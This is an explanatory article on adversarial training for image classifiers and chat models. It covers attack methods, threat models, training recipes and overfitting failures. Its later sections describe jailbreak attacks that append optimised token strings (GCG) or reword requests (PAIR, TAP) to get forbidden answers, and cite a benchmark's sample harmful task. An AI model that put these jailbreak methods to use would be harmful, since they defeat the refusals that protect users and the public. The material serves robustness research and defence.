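# Adversarial training as a defence, and how a separate post-training stage is added to it

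## What adversarial training defends against, and the two meanings of post-training

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, a program attacks the current version of the model, and the model learns the right response to each attack. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, and later applied it to large language models. It has remained effective longer than most defences, but it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and protects best against attacks like those used in training. Developers can add a separate stage afterwards to repair some of the damage, though this may undo the protection.

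### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. The best-known one was made from a photograph of a panda, and surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) still reprint it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to the photograph, and GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled the result a gibbon. The pattern changed each colour value by the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, so the two pictures look the same to a person.

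How much a change to the input harms a network's accuracy depends much more on its direction than on its size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) covered handwritten digits with random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got about half of them right. It got none right when the digits had much smaller changes chosen by an optimisation procedure.

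Someone attacking a language model usually wants a forbidden answer, rather than the wrong answer they would want from a classifier. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests. *HarmBench* (2024), by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, tests such models with 510 harmful tasks, one of which is to write an email persuading a named first-time voter that one party was stuffing ballot boxes. If the model refuses, the attacker can make it comply by appending a string of extra tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), often meaningless to a human. *MixAT* (2025) describes one such attack, GCG, which alters the added tokens step by step to raise the probability that the model gives to the harmful answer. A prompt that gets past a model's refusals is usually called a jailbreak. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), treats altered images and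 jailbreaks as two problems of robustness.

### Why the gradient helps an attacker

A network's loss measures how far its output is from the correct one. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable quantity, that give the rate at which the loss would change if that quantity moved slightly. Ordinary training takes the gradient with respect to the weights, the network's internal numbers, and shifts them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input image, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each colour value would make the classifier more wrong. The attacker then shifts every value in the direction that raises the loss. One backward pass through the network gives all of these slopes, so the attack takes little compute.

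Goodfellow and his co-authors used a weighted sum, the basic operation inside a network, to explain why such small changes are enough. If a sum has *n* inputs whose weights have an average size of *m*, and an attacker shifts each input by a small amount ε in the direction set by the sign of its weight, the sum changes by ε × *m* × *n*. This change grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Shifting each value this way by 8/255 of the full range changes the sum by about 96 times the average size of a weight. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, which fits what Szegedy and his colleagues saw with noise. On this account, the mostly linear behaviour of deep networks is enough to explain the effect,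 whereas earlier speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity.

The search is harder for text, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.007. Attacks on prompts can still use gradients to help choose which tokens to swap.

### Threat models

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. For images, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) expresses the first two parts as the set of all valid images within a distance ε of the original. Two distances are in common use, and the choice between them matters a good deal.

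The ℓ∞ distance (read "l-infinity") between two pictures is the largest change to any single value. An image file stores each pixel's red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change all of these numbers at once, raising or lowering each by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common limit is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker may put the whole change into one value, moving it by half its range, or spread it evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, which moves each by only about 2.3 steps out of 255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones, therefore counts this as a weaker threat than ℓ∞ at 8/255.

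These limits are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the field's main public leaderboard, adopted 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 from earlier work, along with a tighter 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The limits are meant to be small enough that the correct label cannot change. Without a limit, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is robust, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture plain grey, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out. Robustness to these small changes is only a minimum, since a real attacker can also rotate a picture or shift its colours, which neither limit was designed to cover.

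The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. Mądry and his colleagues ran the same seven-step gradient attack on one CIFAR-10 network under three assumptions. An attacker with full access to the network (the white-box setting) cut its accuracy to 50.0%. An attacker who had only an independently trained copy, and attacked the original with pictures designed to fool the copy, cut it to 64.2%. If the copy had gone through no adversarial training, accuracy stayed at 86.0%, close to the 87.3% the network scored without an attack. RobustBench assumes the white-box setting, which is the most severe of the three and probably the right one for testing a defence.

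Text has no equally natural measure of how large a change is. Threat models for chat models tend to specify a kind of edit, such as adding a string of tokens to the request or completely rephrasing it, but leave the allowed size of the edit vague.

### The min-max objective

With a threat model in hand, Mądry and his colleagues could write down what adversarial training tries to achieve:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

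The objective is to find the weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss. For each input *x* with correct answer *y*, the worst-case loss is the highest loss that any permitted change δ can cause.

- *f* with the subscript θ is a model with weights θ, and *L* is its loss when it receives the altered input *x* + δ and the right answer is still *y*.
- The maximum over δ in 𝒮 picks the most damaging change that the threat model allows. For the ℓ∞ limit above, 𝒮 contains every pattern that moves no value by more than 8/255.
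- 𝔼 is the expected value, here the average over examples drawn from the data.
- The minimum over θ is the training itself.

Adversarial training adds a search, the inner maximum over δ, to every update of ordinary training. The inner loop looks for the input with the highest loss under the current weights, and the outer loop then changes the weights to lower the loss on that input. The search has to be repeated as the weights change, because an input that caused an error under earlier weights may no longer cause one.

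A low enough value of this objective would guarantee that no permitted attack can succeed, because even the worst permitted change would cause little loss. In practice, the inner loop finds a bad input with no proof that it is the worst one, so the guarantee depends on the quality of the search. It also does not cover changes outside 𝒮.

Adversarial training for language models takes the same form, with one added term. The inner loop searches for the alteration that makes a harmful answer most likely, and the outer loop trains the model to respond harmlessly anyway. A model trained only this way might lose much of its ordinary usefulness, so *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) writes the objective as an adversarial loss plus a "utility loss". Xhonneux (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous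 Attacks*, computes the utility loss on ordinary data. Examples used to preserve the model's normal behaviour in this way are called a retain set.

### Where the idea came from

Szegedy and his colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in 2013 and were already mixing such examples into training, but finding each one required an optimisation too slow for regular use. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced it with a single gradient calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which made it practical to produce fresh attacks throughout training. They trained a network with equal weight on clean and attacked digits, and its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, so the benefit came from searching for harmful changes. In 2017 Mądry and his colleagues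 supplied the min-max objective, a form that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s, and used a stronger attack of many small steps, projected gradient descent (PGD), for the inner loop. In 2020, after stronger attacks had broken most other proposed defences, a survey by Croce and Hein listed adversarial training among the few that still worked.

### How to measure robustness

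Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a stated attack. Mądry's larger CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training. After adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 87.3% and its robust accuracy against the strongest attack tested was 45.8%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at the same limit under a harder test.

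That harder test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built because authors kept overrating their own defences. Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing that exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so testers attack the model and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. A weak attack misses changes that would fool the model, so it overstates robust accuracy. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures that the previous ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and the fourth uses no gradients, which helps when a defence has merely made the gradients useless (gradient masking). Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found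 a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

AutoAttack is still RobustBench's standard, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes, although Croce and Hein offered it only as a minimum. One recent criticism is that people use it at a single perturbation limit, ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied ε and found that nearly every defence changed its place in the ranking; under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of them moved by five places or more. A model with higher robust accuracy than another at 8/255 can therefore have lower robust accuracy at a different ε.

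For language models, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get the forbidden output. Mazeika and colleagues compute it by running each attack prompt through the model and having a classifier decide whether the reply actually carries out the harmful task, which takes more judgement than checking a label. They found that with older scoring methods, changing only the number of tokens the model may generate could shift the rate by up to 30%, so they fixed the number at 512. Success rates from papers with different settings are therefore hard to compare.

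### Two meanings of post-training

"Post-training" is confusing here because two communities use it differently. In robustness research, it means work on a model after its main training, including any adversarial training, is over. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) divides a model's life into five stages and puts adversarial training under "training". The next stage is "post-training", which the paper defines more narrowly than robustness research in general. The defender receives a finished model that may carry a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off), perhaps with a small set of clean data, and must find or remove the backdoor.

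In language-model laboratories, post-training means everything after pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. It includes fine-tuning on example answers, learning from human preferences and safety training. Adversarial training of a language model is normally part of post-training. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, built theirs into supervised fine-tuning. An engineer at such a laboratory may therefore wonder what "post-training after adversarial training" could add. A less ambiguous term is "a later stage", meaning any separate change to the model after adversarial training has finished, whether by further training or by a fixed operation that involves no training.

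In a recovery pipeline, a later stage repairs damage from an earlier one. It may restore clean accuracy, such as the eight points that Mądry's network lost, or safety, when a developer has weakened a chat model's refusals by tuning it for a new task. It may also remove a backdoor that the model picked up from poisoned training data. Adversarial training does not cause this kind of backdoor and, as Wu and colleagues warn, may not fix it.

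The order of the stages matters because ordinary further training does nothing to preserve robust accuracy as the weights change. It lowers the loss on unaltered examples without searching for adversarial inputs.

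## How to adversarially train an image classifier

### A linear classifier, worked by hand

With a deep network, the inner loop has to search for the worst permitted change, but with a linear classifier, the simplest kind, a short calculation gives it exactly. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, answering +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. For example, if the weights are w = (2, −1, 0.5) and the inputs are x = (0.3, −0.2, 0.4), the total is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0. The margin is the total times the correct label, so if that label is +1, the margin is also 1.0. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and shrinks as it gets closer to a mistake.

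Now let an attacker move every input by up to ε, the ℓ∞ limit. The attacker does most harm by lowering the inputs with positive weights and raising those with negative weights, each by the full ε. Every input then takes ε times the absolute value of its weight off the margin:

$$\text{worst-case margin} = y\,(w\cdot x)-\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

Here the absolute weights add up to 3.5.

| ε | Worst permitted input | Margin | Answer |
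|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, −0.2, 0.4) | 1.0 | +1, correct |
| 0.2 | (0.1, 0, 0.2) | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | +1, correct |
| 0.3 | (0, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.0 − 1.05 = −0.05 | −1, wrong |

Different weights would resist the larger attack. At ε = 0.3, the attacker can reduce the first input to zero and reverse the sign of the second, but can only shrink the third from 0.4 to 0.1. A classifier with weights (0, 0, 0.5) ignores the first two inputs. Its margin is 0.2 on the clean input and 0.05 under the worst attack. Adversarial training pushes weights away from inputs that are useful but easy to cancel, which is one way to explain why clean accuracy tends to fall.

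For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, Goodfellow and colleagues put the worst-case margin into the training loss, which becomes log(1 + exp(−margin)). This margin includes the sum of absolute weights, which L1 weight decay also uses to penalise large weights. Here the sum is inside the loss, so its effect fades once the classifier is right by a wide margin. In their example, an ordinary logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% wrong when the images were adversarially perturbed with ε = 0.25.

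### From one step to many

FGSM, the one-step attack from 2014, applies the same idea to any network:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

In the linear example, this formula gives exactly the inputs in the table. In a deep network it is only an approximation, because the slopes change as the picture changes. FGSM computes the slopes only once, at the original picture, so a direction that raises the loss at first may lower it further along.

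PGD measures the slopes again after each of its small steps:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big)$$

The change δ starts at a random point within the limit, and α is the step size. The symbol Π stands for projection, which for the ℓ∞ limit clips every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a colour value that starts 5 levels above its original moves to 7 and then to 9, which the projection clips to 8. It stays there unless its slope changes sign. Eight steps of this size can move a value from one end of its range to the other, so a ten-step attack can reach any permitted change from any start.

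To test this search, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no outliers, so they conjectured that other attacks using gradients would not do much better. Their conjecture has held up fairly well. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that, on ImageNet, plain PGD usually comes within one percentage point of the robust accuracy measured with RobustBench's set of attacks.

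Doldo and colleagues also report that when an attack with a fixed step size fails, it often ends up jumping back and forth between the same few points on the edge of the permitted region, so further steps are wasted. Attacks that succeed usually do so early, after a median of three steps on an ordinary ImageNet network, but some pictures require thousands. Seven to ten steps are therefore sensible for training, where the attack must run repeatedly, but too few for a final test.

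### One training update

A complete update for ε = 8/255 looks like this, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

```
for each batch of pictures x with correct labels y:

    # inner loop: attack the current network
    delta = random values between -8/255 and 8/255
    repeat 10 times:
        g     = gradient of loss(f(x + delta), y) with respect to delta
        delta = delta + (2/255) * sign(g)
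        delta = clip(delta, -8/255, 8/255)
        delta = clip(x + delta, 0, 1) - x     # keep a valid picture

    # outer loop: learn the right answer to the attack
    g_w     = gradient of loss(f(x + delta), y) with respect to weights
    weights = weights - learning_rate * g_w
```

The label stays the same throughout, so the network learns to classify the altered image of a cat as a cat. Each update requires eleven backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training, and these passes account for most of the method's computation.

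The outer loop treats δ as a constant, although changing the weights would also change the worst δ. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights can be computed at the worst input, with that input held fixed. The theorem assumes smooth functions and an exact worst case, but common networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily in their experiments. They also saw no need to run the attack from several starts per update, because each picture gets a new random start the next time it is used.

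Network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. The boundary between two classes must avoid a whole box around each picture, so it needs a more complicated shape. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every picture the same label, even though the same networks were accurate after ordinary training.

### Clean pictures, attacked pictures and TRADES

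The update above uses only attacked pictures, following the min-max objective. Goodfellow and colleagues instead trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked digits, which cut the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. On harder datasets, adversarial training has lowered clean accuracy, and developers want some control over how much they lose.

The best-known way to get it is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting the errors under attack into two groups. Some pictures are wrong before anyone touches them. Others are right but lie so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted change pushes them across. TRADES has one term for each group:

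$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. In the second term, *D* measures how much the output on the attacked picture *x′* differs from the output on the clean one, usually as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The weight β (written as 1/λ in the paper) sets the balance between the two terms.

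Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean picture and 0.6 on the attacked one. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 1, the total is 0.33, and about a third of it comes from the ordinary loss. With β = 6, the total is 1.46, and nearly all of it comes from the divergence, so training lowers the total most by bringing the two outputs closer together, even if that makes the network less sure of the clean picture.

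The inner loop also changes. It now searches for the picture whose output differs most from the clean output, without using the label, so the second term can also use unlabelled pictures. At the clean picture, the divergence is at its minimum and every slope is zero, so the attack can't start there. Zhang and colleagues first add a little random noise, then take ten steps of 0.007 with a limit of 0.031, which are close to 2/255 and 8/255.

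They varied β with ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The first increases in β raise robust accuracy by eighteen points and lower clean accuracy by four. Raising β from 3 to 5 adds only one more point of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by two. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 47.04% robust accuracy for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same kind of attack. Much of that gap turned out to come from when training was stopped.

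The usual baselines are still plain PGD training, TRADES, and MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images. Recent work has looked at which images to attack, and how strongly. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) picked out training images that the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual ε. Weakening the attack on those images left robustness almost unchanged, and a suitable weaker attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on all the other images badly damaged robustness. If this holds beyond the small network they used, training with the same ε on every image lowers clean accuracy somewhat with almost no gain in robustness.

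### What has raised the figures since 2017

Mądry and colleagues trained with seven attack steps of size 2/255 on a network ten times wider than the standard one. They called the resulting 45.8% robust accuracy "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to help. The inner loop has barely changed since. The best model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28%, and most of that gain comes from larger networks and much more training data.

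CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification. Researchers therefore use image generators, mostly diffusion models, to produce new pictures of the same ten classes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used up to 300 million of these pictures. Their recipe is otherwise close to the one above: ten steps of 2/255, TRADES with β = 5, slightly softened labels, and a running average of the weights. It reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from the previous best of 71%.

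To find out how far this could go, they trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million pictures and fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* does not. *B* and *E* also depend on how realistic the generated pictures are. A related fit gives the best way to divide compute between network size and training pictures. With good pictures, ten times the compute should go into a network about 3.6 times larger and about 2.7 times as many pictures. With the poorest generator, the best split was a network 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times as many pictures, since extra bad pictures add little. Earlier record-holders had divided their compute inefficiently, and Bartoldson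 and colleagues matched the previous best with 20% less training compute.

The formula also predicts a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Reaching human performance with current methods would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024. Humans also seem to reach only about 90%. In a small test, people disagreed with the original label on roughly a tenth of the attacked pictures, because the attack had changed what the picture showed. An attack within the 8/255 limit therefore sometimes changes the correct label of a 32-by-32-pixel picture, which the limit was supposed to prevent, so 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target.

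Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, warn that using hundreds of millions of generated images makes training and test data less distinct and may make robustness look better than it is. They exclude all extra data from their comparison of training methods. That makes sense for comparing algorithms, but someone who just wants a robust classifier should probably use the generated images and test on data collected separately.

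### Catastrophic overfitting

Most of the computation goes into the attack steps, so training with only one step is faster. Mądry and colleagues tried this with FGSM and found that it worked when ε was small. At larger ε, the networks learned to classify FGSM images correctly but had no resistance to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*.

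Catastrophic overfitting is easy to spot if the developer plots accuracy under a multi-step attack such as PGD. FGSM and PGD accuracy rise together for a while. Then, often within a single epoch (one pass through the training data), PGD accuracy drops to about zero, even on the training images. At the same moment, FGSM accuracy jumps, sometimes above clean accuracy. Clean accuracy may look normal. A developer who monitors only FGSM, the attack used in training, would see what looks like a sudden improvement.

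In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attribute the jump to the fixed length of the FGSM step. Every training attack lands exactly ε away from the clean picture, so the network can lower its loss by classifying correctly at that distance without doing so at shorter ones. They trained a network at 8/255 until it collapsed, then attacked it with FGSM at other sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but fell sharply at 2/255, so an attacker could succeed by changing the picture less. PGD finds these weak points easily because it moves in small steps. The collapse also reinforces itself, because FGSM now produces training pictures with a lower loss than the clean ones, and the network learns nothing useful from them.

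The first fix was to start FGSM from a random point, which helps but mostly delays the collapse. In experiments by Jia, Zhang and colleagues, reported in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start postponed it from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), found that the method still fails at larger ε. They also questioned the original explanation, that random starts make the attacks more varied. They argued that a random start helps because it makes the total change smaller on average, and FGSM's linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. Teymourian and colleagues have since emphasised variety again, specifically in step length. The two accounts overlap, since both attribute the collapse to long steps across a curved loss.

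Another approach is to let the collapse begin and then repair it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, ran FGSM without a random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse began. The network lost its robustness several times, but recovered each time and ended up robust. This method requires regular checks with PGD. So does the simpler remedy of Wong and colleagues, who measure PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stop training when it drops sharply.

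Teymourian and colleagues found a warning sign that takes less computation to check. Each update already computes the gradient twice, once to build the attack and once on the attacked picture to change the weights. If the loss is nearly straight between the two points, the gradients point the same way. In one run, their agreement began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged. SORA, their training method, uses a similar comparison to set the length of the next attack step. It takes the longest step allowed while the slope holds steady, about 5/255 if the slope along the attack has dropped to zero, and half that if the slope has fully reversed. Each colour value then moves by a random fraction of this length. SORA needs no extra passes because it uses the comparison from one batch to set the step length for the next.

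SORA's benefit shows on difficult data. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two well-regarded one-step methods, N-FGSM and AAER, kept under 2%. The gap was much smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA kept 18.56%, N-FGSM 15.52% and AAER 17.18%. On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always chose the longest step, so there was little for it to correct. Success on CIFAR-10 alone is therefore limited evidence that a fix works.

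Pan and Yao give the fairest view of what the shortcut is worth. They trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with over twenty methods and the same settings, three times each. Some of the results are as follows:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM (larger random start) | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 min |
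| NuAT (one step plus a smoothness penalty) | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 min |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 min |

Plain FGSM's accuracy doesn't fall to zero here as it usually does, probably because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network with the best PGD accuracy on held-out pictures, which would come from before any collapse. They averaged the weights in the one-step methods, so those methods should be compared with the last row. NuAT comes within half a point of that row in less than half the time. But ELLE, a one-step method designed to prevent the collapse, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25 points across its three runs, which suggests that one of them collapsed anyway. One-step training is a reasonable choice for experiments, or when computing power is limited, as long as PGD checks run alongside it.

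### Robust overfitting

Training with PGD avoids the sudden collapse, but the network can still slowly get worse on attacked test pictures if training continues too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Ordinary networks, by contrast, can usually keep training without getting worse on test pictures. Rice, Wong and Kolter repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, in which the learning rate (the size of each weight update) drops at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test pictures peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop and was down to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training pictures had kept falling.

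Comparing PGD accuracy on the training and test images distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, it collapses on both. In robust overfitting, it keeps rising on the training images while falling over many epochs on the test images. Clean accuracy again does not reveal the problem. In a TRADES run reported in *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the clean test error was still falling when the robust test error began to rise after epoch 105.

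Robust accuracy can drop by much more than eight points. When Rice and colleagues continued training a public ImageNet model, its robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. They found the same kind of decline on four datasets, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, and with PGD training, FGSM training and TRADES. Larger networks reached higher peaks but still declined afterwards. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly gave a smoother curve with a lower peak, but did not prevent the decline.

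The simplest fix is early stopping. The developer sets some training pictures aside, attacks them with PGD at intervals, and keeps the version of the network that does best on them. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 pictures to choose a version of a small network this way. It had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best version at any point in training. Goodfellow and colleagues had done something similar in 2014, when they noticed that error on clean held-out digits had levelled off while error on attacked ones was still changing.

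Early stopping also explains the reported advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training. The published 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES came from a model saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They then trained the same network with plain PGD, picked its best checkpoint, and measured 57.7% under the same test attack. Most of the apparent progress since 2017 had come from early stopping. TRADES is still worth using for its direct control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

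Standard remedies for overfitting did less well than early stopping. Rice and colleagues got 44.8% when they trained to the end with a penalty on large weights, 51.2% when they blanked out random patches of the pictures, and 50.9% when they blended pairs of pictures. Only extra data clearly beat early stopping. With early stopping and 500,000 additional pictures labelled by an ordinary classifier, the same small network reached 59.8%. This is consistent with the later success of generated data.

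Weight averaging has since become routine, as early stopping had. During training, the developer keeps a second copy of the weights and, after every update, moves it a small fraction of the way towards the current weights. The developer then uses this copy as the finished network. Pan and Yao move it by 0.05% per update, so it reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10. In their results for PGD training, averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% and lowered clean accuracy by three points. It added almost no training time. They kept the best version of every network, with or without averaging, so the gain was in addition to any from early stopping.

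The cause of robust overfitting is less clear. One recent explanation treats training as a contest between the network and the attack, which the network starts to win too easily. Late in training, it can memorise fragile details of the attacked training pictures that don't help it with new ones. In its survey of earlier work, *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) notes two kinds of remedy that follow from this explanation: limiting how closely the network can fit the data, or strengthening the attack as training goes on. Wu and colleagues try to separate the two sides of the contest by freezing a pretrained network, attacking its internal features, and training only a small added module to resist. They report no robust overfitting.

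Their robustness figures need careful interpretation because they assume an attacker who knows the original network but not the added module. This is a weaker threat than the white-box attacks behind the other results here. In one test, accuracy was 97.6% under PGD but only 94.3% on clean images, so the attack was evidently not aimed at the whole classifier. They acknowledge that an attacker who obtains the module reduces the robustness to that of the original network.

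## How to adversarially train a language model

### What changes when the input is text

An attacker has to change text by whole tokens, not by small amounts as with a picture, so the inner loop has to search among strings of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. The attacker can use the gradient to find promising swaps, but has to run the model on each one to see whether it helps.

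Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that the goal is also different for chat models than for image classifiers. A classifier should keep the same label when someone alters the picture, while a chat model can give many acceptable replies but should avoid harmful ones, whatever the prompt.

The inner loop therefore targets a particular harmful answer. Each training example has three parts: a harmful request, a harmful answer, and a safe answer, usually a refusal. Language models can write all three. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), one model wrote the requests, a compliant model answered them, and a cautious model refused them.

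### Searching for token strings

According to Xhonneux, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), released with HarmBench, was the first adversarial training method to make a chat model more robust to several kinds of attack. Earlier researchers had trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with poor results. R2D2 instead runs GCG, the token-swapping search, against the model during training.

Finding attack strings is slow. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to find one for a model with 7 billion weights. Their method, R2D2, uses eight strings per update for 500 updates, so fresh searches would take about 1,300 GPU-hours. R2D2 avoids most of that time by keeping a pool of 180 strings throughout training. For each update, it draws eight strings from the pool, improves each with five search steps against the current weights, and trains the model on the results.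 Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the strings varied. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, then one of the most robust open models. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that training may need to include several different attacks.

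The adversarial strings used in training can be short. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Fu and colleagues that training on strings of one length also protects against much longer ones, and that the protected length grows as the square of the training length.

### Changing the embeddings

Searching over tokens takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for an inner loop that takes less, as *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attack can change these numbers by small amounts, so it can work much as it does on images.

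Xhonneux's method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), adds a small change to the embedding of every token in the request. Ten gradient steps adjust these changes to make the harmful answer more likely. CAT caps the ℓ2 size of each change at 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model.

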